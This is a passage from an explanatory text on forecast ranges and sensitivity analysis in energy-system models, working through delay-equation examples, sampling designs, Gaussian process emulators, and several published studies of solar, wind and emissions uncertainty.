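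Modellers can check whether a cap decides their result by looking at its shadow price, which solvers report. This is how much the total cost would fall if the cap were slightly looser. If the shadow price is high in most years, the cap largely determines the projection, and the team should publish results for a higher and a lower cap.

The delay equation offers another way to set the cap. With r = 0.5, a three-year lead time limits growth to 27 per cent a year, and a one-year lead time limits it to 42 per cent. The cap is then based only partly on measurement, because researchers can measure lead times but still have to estimate r from past growth or judgement.

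## From parameter ranges to a forecast range

Modellers rarely know the reinvestment rate r in the delay equation, or the lead time τ, but they can usually put a range on each. To turn those ranges into a range for growth, they solve the equation many times. Suppose r is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 a year and τ is 0.5, 1.75 or 3 years. (The lead times are the ends and midpoint of Burton and colleagues' range for solar.) Each of the nine pairs gives a growth factor over ten years:

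| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.75 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| r = 0.5 | 59 | 19.5 | 11 |
| r = 0.7 | 212 | 40 | 18.5 |

For the middle entry, a growth rate of 0.297 solves the equation because 0.5 × e^(−0.297 × 1.75) = 0.297. Ten years of growth at that rate multiplies capacity by e^2.97, or about 19.5.

A team that solved the equation once, using the middle value of each input, would publish 19.5 with no range. The median of the nine results, 18.5, is close to that. A reader who saw only the median wouldn't know whether the results all fell between 17 and 20. Across the nine results, an industry that starts with 100 GW ends with anywhere from about 600 GW to 21,000 GW.

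The mean of the nine growth factors is 43, which is higher than seven of them. Most of that comes from the one run that gives 212, and without that run the mean would be 22. The result also depends on whether the modeller averages growth factors or growth rates. The nine growth rates average 0.31 a year, which corresponds to 22-fold growth, about half the 43-fold mean.

At constant demand, a technology that starts at 2 per cent of electricity can grow at most 50-fold, so a 212-fold increase is also impossible for solar at that stage. If the modeller caps the two highest results at 50, the mean falls from 43 to 24 and the median stays at 18.5. Extreme runs are useful partly because they show where the equation stops describing a real industry. Dropping the 212-fold run without fixing the equation would hide the fault, which probably also makes a run with 40-fold growth too high.

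### The procedure

With a larger model the steps are the same:

1. Choose the inputs to vary, and list the ones that stay fixed.
2. Set a range for each, from measurements, published studies or expert judgement.
3. Choose a distribution, which sets how often each part of the range comes up.
4. Decide which inputs vary together.
5. Draw a set of input combinations.
6. Run the model once for each combination.
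7. Report the median and an interval, and the shape of the results if it is unusual.

People often call this Monte Carlo simulation when they draw the combinations at random. Most of the judgement goes into the first four steps, before anyone runs the model.

An input that stays fixed adds nothing to the forecast range, however uncertain its real value is. In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) point out that the uncertainties belong to the system that modellers study, so using a simpler model with fewer inputs does not make the future less uncertain. The simpler model may produce a narrower range, which readers can easily mistake for better knowledge.

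The assumed distribution affects the forecast even when the ranges don't change. The nine-run grid gives a third of the weight to each end of each range. If every value between the ends is equally likely instead, the median is still about 19, but the mean drops from 43 to about 27, and the central 90 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 77. A result of 212 is still possible, but only if both inputs are at the ends of their ranges.

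Deciding which inputs vary together can matter even more. The grid treats r and τ as independent, but a rush to build might lengthen queues for equipment, so that a high r comes with a long lead time. If the two always moved together in this way, only three of the nine pairs could occur, with growth factors of 14, 19.5 and 18.5. Alternatively, a well-organised industry might both reinvest and build quickly, so that a high r comes with a short lead time. The three growth factors would then be 6, 19.5 and 212. The ranges for r and τ are the same in both cases, but the highest growth factor is 1.4 times the lowest in the first case and 36 times the lowest in the second.

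Modellers seldom have data on such links, so they group inputs by judgement. Burton and colleagues, for example, vary the learning rates of onshore and offshore wind together, and do the same with all the discount rates. They also use one rate of solar cannibalisation for the whole world in each run. This widens the global range, because a high value in India can't offset a low value in China. If five regions of equal size each had their own independent value, the spread of the worldwide average would be narrower by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Regional rates are probably neither identical nor independent, since regions share technology but have different grids.

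### Choosing the runs

A grid becomes impractical with more than a few inputs. At three levels per input, it takes 9 runs for two inputs, 243 for five and 59,049 for ten. At ten minutes a run, the ten-input grid would take 410 days on one machine.

An alternative is random sampling, in which a program repeatedly draws a value for every input from its distribution and runs the model. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of inputs. With 500 runs, the value estimated as the 95th percentile could actually be anywhere from about the 93rd to the 97th. With 10,000 runs, that range narrows to about 94.6 to 95.4.

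Random draws do leave gaps, though. If a program draws five random values of r, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them falls in the lowest fifth of the range. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For n runs, the modeller cuts each input's range into n slices of equal probability, uses each slice exactly once, and pairs the slices of different inputs at random. Here is a five-run sample for the delay equation, with the midpoint of each slice as its value:

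| r | τ | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.75 | 10-fold |
| 0.42 | 0.75 | 27-fold |
| 0.50 | 2.75 | 12-fold |
| 0.58 | 1.25 | 39-fold |
| 0.66 | 2.25 | 25-fold |

These five runs include five different values of each input, whereas the nine runs of the grid include only three. Five runs are still too few to estimate a percentile. The method also guarantees coverage only for each input separately. A random pairing could match the values of r and τ in order from lowest to highest, leaving most combinations untested. Modellers therefore often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep one whose points are well spread out.

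In *Optimally Emulating Smooth Functions for Bayesian Analyses*, Pratt, Savchuk and colleagues (2026) choose the points at which to run the model by minimising the error they expect when predicting its output between runs. They can estimate that error before running the model. For smooth functions, their placement did significantly better than random points or a Latin hypercube.

No design can cover all the combinations of many inputs. Elder and colleagues use geometry to explain what this means for the central case, the run with every input at its middle value. They scale each input from 0 to 1 and allow it three equally likely values, 0, 0.5 and 1. With ten inputs, the central case is one of 59,049 combinations. They measure each combination's distance from the central case as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The average distance is 0.33 with one input, 0.68 with three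 and 4.08 with a hundred. As the number of inputs grows, a smaller share of the combinations lies near the central case, and Elder and colleagues conclude that the central projection represents the possible scenarios less and less well.

The argument is sound for inputs, but the central case can still give a typical output. If a forecast adds up the effects of ten independent inputs, high values tend to cancel low ones, and the central case gives exactly the mean and the median. Even in the nine-run grid, where the effects don't simply add up, the central run is close to the median. The central case can't show the spread of outputs in any model, and it is a poor guide even to a typical output when a model has tipping points, such as the small cost advantage at which a solver switches from gas to solar, because it may fall on either side of one.

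Elder and colleagues accept that the number of inputs that matter is often smaller than it looks, because some inputs move together and others hardly affect the result. They also point out that if 15 independent inputs follow normal distributions (bell curves), there is an even chance that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its average. With 250 inputs, there is an even chance that at least one ends up more than three standard deviations away. A future in which every input stays close to its expected value is therefore unlikely.

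### Emulators

Some models are too slow to run thousands of times. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of the model, fitted to a limited number of runs, that predicts the model's output for new inputs. The most common kind is a Gaussian process, which gives a margin of error with each prediction.

The idea is that similar inputs should give similar outputs. The analyst begins with a rough trend that predicts the output from the inputs, then corrects it with what the model did nearby. With only one run to learn from, the prediction at a new point and its standard deviation are:

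prediction = m + ρ(y₁ − m₁)

standard deviation = σ √(1 − ρ²)

Here m and m₁ are the trend's values at the new point and at the point of the run, y₁ is the run's output, σ is the typical size of departures from the trend, and ρ is the correlation between the departures at the two points, which falls as the points get further apart. Suppose the trend gives a growth rate of 0.30 a year at both points, a nearby run gave 0.34, ρ is 0.8 and σ is 0.05. The prediction is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At the point of the run, ρ is 1, so the prediction is 0.34 with a standard deviation of zero. Far from the run, ρ is close to zero, so the emulator's prediction is close to the trend's value and its standard deviation is close to σ.

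With many runs, the same calculation uses matrices:

μ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = σ² − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x)

The vector y holds the outputs of all the runs and m holds the trend at the same points. K contains the covariance between every pair of runs, and c(x) the covariance between the new point x and each run. Together they give the most weight to nearby runs, and they prevent a cluster of near-identical runs from counting several times over. (The formulas treat the trend as known. In practice analysts estimate it, which adds a little to the error.)

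A Gaussian process needs few training runs. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026), a study of climate modelling, uses one to emulate an atmospheric model because only some hundreds of runs of the model were available for training. It then samples the emulator in place of the model.

Emulators have two main weaknesses. They reproduce any mistake in the model they imitate, because they learn only from that model. They also assume that its output changes fairly smoothly. FTT:Power suits this assumption because its investors shift gradually as costs change. A cost-optimising model that jumps between technologies can also be emulated, but less easily near the jumps. Elder and colleagues praise a 2023 study by Neumann and Brown that used fast emulators to cover more than 50,000 cases in PyPSA-Eur, an optimising model of Europe's power system.

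### Thirty inputs and 500 runs

Burton and colleagues combine these ranges for FTT:Power. Earlier studies ran the FTT models directly, either changing inputs systematically or drawing them at random. The new design varies 30 inputs, 15 of which describe technology and the economy. Besides learning, lead times, lifetimes, discount rates, demand and cannibalisation, these 15 include coal and gas prices, which vary by two standard deviations either side of each region's average over the past five years.

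The other 15 inputs describe policy. The researchers divide the world into China, the United States, India, the rest of the Global North and the rest of the Global South, and give each region one input for phasing out fossil-fuel plants, one for subsidies and one for carbon prices. An input of 0 means current policy and 1 means the most ambitious level. A phase-out input of 0.5 halves the fossil-fuel capacity that investors would otherwise add, and a carbon-price input of 1 sets a price that rises from $62 a tonne in 2022 to $564 in 2050. The US subsidy input is an exception, because its lower half represents a government that withdraws support for renewables.

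The team ran FTT:Power 500 times, using Latin hypercube sampling to choose the input values. Even with only two levels each, 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations, so 500 runs sample them very thinly. This works only because the output changes smoothly and many of the inputs have little effect.

They then trained 24 Gaussian process emulators, one for each output in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The global outputs were solar capacity, onshore wind capacity and emissions from power generation. The outputs for India were the same three plus the average cost of electricity and the share of renewables.

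The researchers trained each emulator on 400 of the 500 runs and compared its predictions with the other 100. They also ran a leave-one-out test, in which the emulator predicts each run from all the others. These tests show how well an emulator does at typical points. They are less informative about the far corners of the input space, where few runs lie and the most extreme results tend to occur.

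To produce a forecast range, the team fixed the policy inputs at a chosen level and drew 20,000 combinations of the remaining inputs, with every value in each range equally likely. For each combination, they drew a result at random using the emulator's predicted value and margin of error, so the forecast range also includes the emulator's own uncertainty. Three global policy levels require 60,000 predictions for each output, 120 times the 500 runs the team made of FTT:Power. The team can change the input distributions and repeat the process without running FTT:Power again. This would be much harder if they had built the distributions into the original runs.

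Under current policy, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the power sector's emissions in 2050 are 12.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year apart when only the 15 technical and economic inputs vary. That gap is nearly as large as the median emissions in the runs with short lead times and high cannibalisation, which are about 14.5 billion tonnes. In the most common outcome, emissions are higher in 2050 than in 2030.

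The researchers also split the runs by lead time and cannibalisation. They call lead times "fast" when those for solar, onshore wind and grid connections are all in the lower half of their ranges, and "slow" when all three are in the upper half. High cannibalisation raises median emissions in 2050 by 3.6 to 4.7 billion tonnes under current policy and by 0.6 to 2.3 billion under the middle level of policy, depending on lead times. The fast and slow groups are extremes. If the inputs are independent, each group contains only one combination in eight, and the other three quarters are mixed.

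Stronger policy narrows the 12.2 billion tonne range by a third, to about 8 billion. The median falls by a larger proportion. In the group with fast lead times and high cannibalisation, for example, the middle level of policy cuts it from 14.5 to 5.5 billion tonnes. The range therefore narrows in tonnes but widens relative to the median. A planner who cares about the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air will prefer the measure in tonnes.

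The width of these ranges depends heavily on step 2 of the procedure. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that their wide ranges for poorly measured inputs could overstate the benefits of strict policy. They repeated part of the analysis with a narrower range for cannibalisation and reached similar conclusions about which inputs matter, but a narrower input range would still have given a narrower forecast range. Their analysis covers only parametric uncertainty, so different equations would also change the range.

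### The IEA's narrower range

Burton and colleagues contrast their results with the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s 2024 *World Energy Outlook*, whose sensitivity analysis, they say, suggests that emissions in 2030 could be 1.6 per cent higher or lower than projected. The IEA describes that analysis as several sensitivity cases on factors that affect demand for oil, gas and electricity in the Stated Policies Scenario. If the percentage applies to all energy emissions, which peak at just over 38 billion tonnes according to the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*, the difference is about 0.6 billion tonnes either way.

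The agency's range for the whole energy system is 1.2 billion tonnes, about a tenth of the 12.2 billion that Burton and colleagues give for electricity alone. They attribute the difference to the broader set of uncertainties they include. That is probably part of the explanation, because the agency's cases concentrate on demand, while Burton and colleagues also cover construction times and the falling value of solar output.

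But the two figures are for different years, and when growth compounds, the range of results widens greatly over time. In the nine-run grid, the highest result is 6 times the lowest after five years and 36 times after ten. Many of the power plants that will run in 2030 already exist or are under construction, so no reasonable set of inputs would give a range of 12 billion tonnes that soon. A fair test would compare both methods for the same year and the same emissions. The 1.6 per cent still seems too narrow to be a guide to uncertainty beyond 2030, though readers might be tempted to use it as one.

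The agency's latest outlook, published in November 2026, still presents uncertainty mainly as a small number of separate paths. Evans reports that it keeps the previous year's three main scenarios and adds a "case" in which countries respond more strongly to the disruption of oil and gas supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. Demand for oil and gas could fall more steeply in that case. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible energy futures, four of which show only small reductions in fossil fuel use. Evans also notes that the main scenarios changed little from the previous edition, although the agency writes of "profound uncertainty" and calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history.

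Each separate path helps answer a clear question about policy, and a minister can follow the reasoning from the assumption to the result. But nobody can calculate a 5th or 95th percentile from five paths designed for different purposes. The agency could keep its scenarios and follow the seven steps within each one, as Burton and colleagues did for their three levels of policy.

### Ten thousand runs for Germany and Great Britain

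A modeller can also do without an emulator if the model is fast enough. In *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems*, Müller, Schöb and colleagues (2026) ran a cost-optimising model 10,000 times for each country. Earlier studies of this kind often used fewer than 500 runs.

A single run takes 10 to 25 minutes on a powerful computer, so 10,000 runs would take 69 to 174 days one after another. The team had already simplified the model to reach that speed. It represents a year with 300 time steps instead of 8,760 hourly ones, and it takes demand from industry, transport and buildings as given. The researchers found that a more detailed version gave very similar results for the power system.

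Müller and colleagues, like Burton and colleagues, took ranges for most inputs from the literature, but they interpreted them differently. They treated the ends of a published range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution, so about one draw in ten falls outside the range, whereas a uniform distribution would produce none outside it. The two distributions have nearly equal standard deviations (about 0.61 and 0.58 of the range's half-width), so the choice matters mainly for the extremes. Müller and colleagues also deliberately widened the ranges of the inputs that interested them most. This is a good way to explore a technology's prospects, but part of the spread in the results then reflects the researchers' interests.

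Their main innovation concerns how inputs change over time. The model needs a value for each input every five years. If these values were drawn independently, an electrolyser (a machine that splits water to make hydrogen) could be 65 per cent efficient in 2030 and 58 per cent in 2035. Such a decline is implausible because engineers usually retain the knowledge needed to build the more efficient machine.

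Rejecting any draw that is worse than the one before and trying again can be slow, and it distorts the distributions, because a lucky early draw forces all the later ones to be at least as good. The team instead used a Gaussian copula, which links several random quantities without changing the distribution of any of them. The program draws a set of linked percentile ranks, one for each year, with a correlation of 0.9. It sorts these ranks to keep the path moving in the right direction, then converts each into a value using that year's own distribution. Runs with cheap batteries in 2030 therefore tend to have cheap batteries in 2040 too, and the spread across all runs in each year remains what the researchers intended.

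They drew fuel prices independently for each model year, since prices can go up as well as down. This probably understates the risk of a long period of high prices. Over five model years, the average of independent draws varies only 45 per cent as much as a single year's price. With a correlation of 0.9 between any two years, it would vary 96 per cent as much. The figure for actual fuel prices is probably somewhere in between, because a war or a new pipeline can affect prices for years.

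The team also ran the model once with every input at its mean, as most studies do. In that run, wind is the largest renewable source in both countries. The 10,000 runs support this, since German wind power exceeds 400 terawatt-hours in 2045 in 95 per cent of them. But the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles is about 350 terawatt-hours, and German solar ranges from about 200 to 750 terawatt-hours. All these runs reach the same emissions target, so the ranges show how much the lowest-cost system for meeting it varies with the assumptions.

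The British results for nuclear power show why step 7 includes the shape of the distribution. The runs form two groups, one with up to about 400 terawatt-hours of nuclear power and the other with little or none. A mean or median could fall in the gap between the groups and describe a system that almost no run produced. Even a 90 per cent interval would wrongly suggest that the middle values are the most likely.

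Müller and colleagues explain the two groups with a threshold cost. For small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build partly in factories, the model usually builds some in 2030 if they cost less than about 5,010 euros per kilowatt. Below that threshold, output rises roughly in line with the fall in cost. The threshold is not exact, because the result also depends on what everything else costs. In a few runs the model builds these reactors at 6,600 euros, and in a few others it builds none even at 2,600.

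Narrow ranges need the same scrutiny as wide ones. Coal disappears from the German system in almost every run, mainly because the modellers treated the legal requirement to close coal plants by 2038 as fixed. The narrow range for coal is therefore little help in judging whether a future government might change the law.

### When the width changes the decision

Modellers can also vary the width of the input ranges. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) does this for firms considering language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Its example is the security operations centre, a team that watches a company's computers for attacks. The paper's model weighs the analyst time a language model saves against its price, the equipment, and the time people spend checking its work and redoing what it gets wrong.

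Casoria and colleagues centre each uncertain input on a published benchmark and run the simulation at several levels of uncertainty. Most of the arrangements they test lose money. The profitable ones combine low upfront costs and low uncertainty with an accurate model that the firm accesses over the internet instead of running on its own machines.

Low uncertainty matters because a cautious firm looks at the bottom of the range as well as the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm expects to save 20 per cent of its operating costs and will invest only what it is 95 per cent sure of recovering. If the standard deviation of the saving is 5 percentage points, the 5th percentile is a saving of about 12 per cent, and the firm can invest up to that amount. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the expected saving is the same, but the 5th percentile is a loss of about 5 per cent,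 and the firm should not invest.

In the low-uncertainty simulations, the most accurate language models justify upfront spending of about 10 per cent of the centre's usual operating costs. Letting them work without human supervision raises this to between 80 and 90 per cent, while removing the cost of redoing their mistakes raises it only to 20 per cent. A firm could narrow its own range for accuracy by running a small trial first, and that alone might make a rejected investment acceptable, even if the trial left the original estimate unchanged.

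## Finding which parameters matter

A trial that narrows the range of one input is worth paying for only if that input causes much of the spread in the forecast. A team with thirty uncertain inputs can't study them all closely, so it needs to know which to study first. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input changes a model's output. Analysts mostly use one of three methods, which need very different numbers of model runs and miss different things.

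### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the analyst starts from the central case and changes one input at a time, running the model with that input at the bottom and then the top of its range before resetting it. Thirty inputs take 61 runs, including the central case, and any change in the output comes from the one input that was changed.

In the delay equation, the central case gives 19.5-fold growth in ten years. Varying the reinvestment rate alone gives 8-fold to 40-fold growth, and varying the lead time alone gives 11-fold to 59-fold, so lead time looks somewhat more important. Varying one parameter at a time thus gives a range of 8-fold to 59-fold, much narrower than the full nine-run grid's range of 6-fold to 212-fold. It misses the highest result, which combines a high reinvestment rate with a short lead time. Adding the two separate gains, 20.5 and 39.5, to the central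 case predicts only 79.5-fold growth for that combination.

The more inputs a model has, the more combinations the method leaves out. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* makes the point with geometry. Suppose the analyst scales every input to run from 0 to 1, so that all the combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1. Every one-at-a-time run is at most half a unit from the centre, so all of them lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With d inputs, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

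V = π^(d/2) / [2ᵈ Γ(d/2 + 1)]

For even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2, so with ten inputs V is π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.25 per cent.

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 30 | about 2 parts in 10¹⁴ |

In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) conclude that varying one input at a time leaves more than 99.75 per cent of a ten-input space unexplored and is perfunctory unless the model has been proved linear.

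The volume argument shows how little of the input space the method explores, but not how wrong its answer will be. Any practical set of runs is sparse in thirty dimensions. The unexplored space matters when inputs interact, because an input's effect there can differ from its effect where the model was run. If the effects add up, changing one input at a time gives the right answer, even for curved effects, provided the analyst tries enough values of each input to trace the curve.

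### Morris screening

Morris screening, which its inventor published in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. The analyst picks a random combination of inputs and runs the model, then changes one input by a fixed step Δ and runs it again. The change in output divided by Δ is an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [y(x with input i raised by Δ) − y(x)] / Δ

The analyst leaves that input at its new value, changes another, and continues until every input has changed once. The process then restarts from a new random combination of values. With R starting points and p inputs, the method takes R(p + 1) runs, so ten starting points and thirty inputs take 310.

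Each input now has R elementary effects. The mean of their absolute values, μ*, measures the input's influence. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, measures how much the effect varies across the input space. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains how to use μ* and σ to sort inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects, and those with large effects that are nonlinear or depend on other inputs.

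On the nine-run grid, shortening the lead time by one step (1.25 years) adds between 2 and 172 to the growth factor, and about 42 on average. Raising the reinvestment rate by one step (0.2) adds between 5 and 153, and about 40 on average. The average effects are nearly equal, but the wide ranges show that neither input has a fixed effect.

Morris screening can't separate the effects of curvature from those of interaction, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out. It also doesn't measure the fraction of the spread that each input causes. With few starting points, it may miss an input that has an effect only in some parts of the input space. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant that reduces this risk by adding runs only for the inputs that look unimportant.

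### Variance shares that include interactions

The first-order variance share, introduced earlier, covers only what an input explains by itself. The total share adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except i]) / Var(Y)

The fraction on the right is what an analyst could explain by knowing every other input, so T is what remains.

In the nine-run grid, lead time alone explains 36 per cent of the variance in the growth factor, the reinvestment rate alone explains 31 per cent, and their interaction explains the remaining 33 per cent. Each parameter's total share includes the whole interaction, so the total shares are 69 per cent for lead time and 64 per cent for the reinvestment rate, which add up to 133 per cent.

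The gap between an input's total and first-order shares shows how much it interacts with the others. A total share of zero means that the input has no influence, so the analyst can fix it at any value in its range. A first-order share of zero doesn't justify fixing the input, because it may still matter in combination with others.

The method's main drawback is the number of model runs it needs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a model with 12 inputs needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening. An emulator can make this many runs practical. Standard calculations also assume that the inputs vary independently. Variance is a poor summary when results fall into separate groups, as the British nuclear results did.

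A single set of shares can also hide changes in importance across the input space. In *Beyond Global Importance*, Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026) describe a power system where demand matters most overall, but storage may matter more when imports are limited. They propose an index from 0 to 1 that measures how much the shares differ between regions. If one of two inputs accounts for 80 per cent of the explained variance in one region and 20 per cent in another, the index is 0.6.

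### Cannibalisation and lead times in FTT:Power

Burton and colleagues ranked their 30 inputs by changing one at a time in the emulators. For the global ranking, they held policy at its current level and the technical and economic inputs at their midpoints. They then combined each input's effects on solar capacity, onshore wind capacity and power-sector emissions in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Cannibalisation and lead times ranked above regional policies.

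Which parameters matter most depends on the output and the year. Cannibalisation causes most of the variation in solar and wind capacity. Emissions depend heavily on electricity demand in the near term, but solar cannibalisation has the largest effect later. Discount rates matter for onshore wind, but less over time.

Among the policies, phasing out fossil-fuel plants has the strongest effect, especially in China. Demand is growing faster in poorer countries, so phase-outs in India and the rest of the Global South increasingly affect global emissions, while the effect of those in the Global North declines. Carbon prices matter more later, partly because the assumed price keeps rising. Subsidies, including their withdrawal in the United States, matter mostly in the early years.

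The relative importance of the other inputs also shifted when the team set every policy input to its maximum. For India, where the team started from the middle level of policy, phase-outs affect emissions and the share of renewables but not the average price of electricity. Subsidies affect the price but have little effect on emissions, because they mostly move investment from one renewable technology to another.

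Cannibalisation could have ranked first simply because its range is very wide. The team repeated the analysis with a narrower range and reached similar conclusions. They also repeated it with the other inputs fixed at different values, as a substitute for a method that captures interactions. These checks are sensible, but the emulators would have made it practical to calculate variance shares. If 12 inputs take 14,000 runs, 30 inputs take roughly 32,000 with the usual design, about half as many as the team's emulators produced for each global output.

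A bigger problem is that solar cannibalisation is a single worldwide input, while each policy input covers only one region. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison. In their results, high cannibalisation adds at most 4.7 billion tonnes to median emissions in 2050 under current policy, whereas raising policy everywhere to the middle level removes 6.3 to 9.3 billion tonnes in the cases they describe. So cannibalisation matters more than the policy of any one region, but probably less than policy as a whole.

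### A different ranking for the United States

Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) reached a very different ranking in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA*. They ran a cost-optimising model of the whole energy system in 2030 separately for each of the 48 contiguous states, and applied Morris screening to 342 inputs.

In 43 states, the price a state receives for natural gas it exports to its neighbours was among the three most important inputs for the cost of supplying one more unit of energy. The price it pays for imported gas was among the top three in 32 states, and the cost of petrol was in 24. In California, Maine, Massachusetts and New York, the most important input was the state's requirement for renewable electricity.

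For emissions including methane, the input that mattered most in 38 states was methane's global warming potential, the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that one tonne of methane counts as. Leakage rates from the gas system came next. For carbon dioxide alone, different inputs mattered, such as the limit on electric car adoption, which ranked in the top five in 18 states.

Earlier studies of similar models had mostly found that demand, fuel costs, discount rates and technology costs mattered most. Barnes and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of outputs and their short horizon. Forecasters know fairly well what a solar farm will cost in the next five years, so the range of possible costs is far narrower than it is over thirty years and can't change the results much.

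### Why sound analyses disagree

A parameter's rank depends on both how strongly the model responds to it and the range the analyst gave it. In the nine-run grid, halving the width of the lead-time range around its midpoint cuts lead time's first-order share from 36 to 22 per cent and raises the reinvestment rate's from 31 to 62 per cent. This reverses their order, although the equation is the same. Where Barnes and colleagues found no published range for an input, they assumed 5 per cent either way. But they varied state renewable requirements from zero to the full target, which helps to explain why this policy ranks so high.

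The choice of output can also reverse the order. If the analyst records the yearly growth rate instead of the growth factor after ten years, the reinvestment rate explains 50 per cent of the variance and lead time 43 per cent. Burton and colleagues' ranking could not include methane's warming potential, because their emissions figures count only carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as 27 to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 81 to 83 over 20 years, so most of the range reflects the choice of period rather than uncertainty.

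Which parameters matter also depends on what the model covers. Barnes and colleagues run each state alone, so gas import and export prices are inputs. In a model that joined the states, trade between them would largely determine those prices, and other inputs would take their place in the ranking.

Climate policy can change how parameters rank even within one model. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) studied machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It varied 36 inputs to WITCH, drawing 3,000 combinations for each of two levels of climate policy. The maximum growth rate and the size and timing of subsidies mattered most. Subsidies mattered less under the stricter policy, which already rewards removing carbon dioxide.

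Most technical inputs, including construction costs, had little influence in either case. This is partly because the growth limit, when it binds, can hide the effect of cost, as in the earlier example. The researchers took their growth ranges partly from other technologies and partly from their own assumptions.

### Common practice, and when the simple method is enough

Research on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment, relies almost entirely on local methods, which test a model only near a chosen case. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers and classed 94 per cent as leaning towards local methods. Two-thirds changed one input at a time, and 22 per cent changed two. Only four papers used a global method, which varies all the inputs together over their full ranges. The sample includes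 only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so the field as a whole probably does less of it, though other fields may do better.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep using the simple method. It is easy to interpret, the model is less likely to crash near its central case, and they trust that case. A global analysis may also produce an inconveniently wide range.

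Changing one input at a time is good enough when the inputs' effects add up. As a quick check, the analyst can do one extra run that changes the most important inputs together, then compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. In the delay equation, the separate effects predict a growth factor of 79.5, but the actual factor is 212, so the method fails. For the growth rate, they predict 0.48 and the actual value is 0.54, which is close enough for a rough ranking. The check can miss interactions elsewhere in the input ranges, so it is worth repeating with each input moved to the opposite end of its range.

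The method also works for small changes around a well-known starting point, because most smooth models are nearly linear over short distances, and it can find coding errors with little computation. *Scaling Analysis in a Multi-Energy System* (2024) uses it to remove unimportant inputs before calculating variance shares. That is riskier, because it would remove an input that matters only in combination with others. Morris screening is safer if the team can run the model a few hundred times.

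### What to measure and what to state

An input's first-order share is the percentage by which the variance would fall, on average, if forecasters learned the input's true value. A forecaster who wants a narrower range should therefore start with the inputs with the largest first-order shares, and use total shares to decide which inputs to leave alone. For FTT:Power, the obvious priorities are lead times, and cannibalisation outside Europe and the United States.

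A narrower range doesn't always help a decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) measures an input's importance by how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the input's value is known beforehand. Suppose a manufacturer will build a factory if solar grows more than fivefold. Solar grows more than that in all nine runs of the grid, so measuring lead times wouldn't change the decision, even though they cause much of the spread.

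Measurement can't settle a future government's policy or the period over which to count methane. Forecasters should state such choices beside the headline number, along with any influential input they can't yet measure well. Burton and colleagues conclude, for instance, that earlier projections of India's renewable share hold only if lead times and cannibalisation turn out favourably. In Chiani and colleagues' results, carbon dioxide removal reaches a billion tonnes a year by 2050 only in runs where the subsidy peaks at 425 dollars a tonne or more.

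For the delay equation, a suitable statement would be: "Capacity grows about 20-fold in ten years if each running gigawatt leads to half a gigawatt of new construction a year and plants take 21 months to build. If plants take three years to build, capacity grows 11-fold."

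## When a forecast range can be read as a probability

Even a clearly stated conditional forecast does not show how likely its conditions are, which someone deciding whether to build a panel factory would also like to know. Whether a shaded band around a chart's central line shows this, as it seems to, depends on how the forecaster made the band.

### Three ways to draw the same band

Suppose three charts each show solar supplying 20 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, with a band from 10 to 40 per cent labelled "90 per cent range".

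For one chart, an analyst collected published scenarios and left out the highest and lowest 5 per cent. The remaining band is a scenario spread, which describes what modelling teams chose to run and publish. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) print similar spreads beside their own forecast in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience*, but warn that the two are not directly comparable because nobody sampled the scenarios systematically.

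The band on another chart comes from running one model thousands of times with inputs drawn from assumed ranges, which is how Burton and colleagues got their 12.2 billion tonne range for emissions. This band is a model-run range, and the runs are not evidence that the input ranges or the equations are right.

For the remaining chart, a forecaster applied a method to old data and found that about nine in ten later outcomes fell inside the resulting bands. This band is a backtested interval, and it is the only one of the charts' bands with evidence that "90 per cent" means 90 per cent. That evidence comes from past cases, so it applies to solar in 2050 only if solar behaves like them.

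### Counting scenarios

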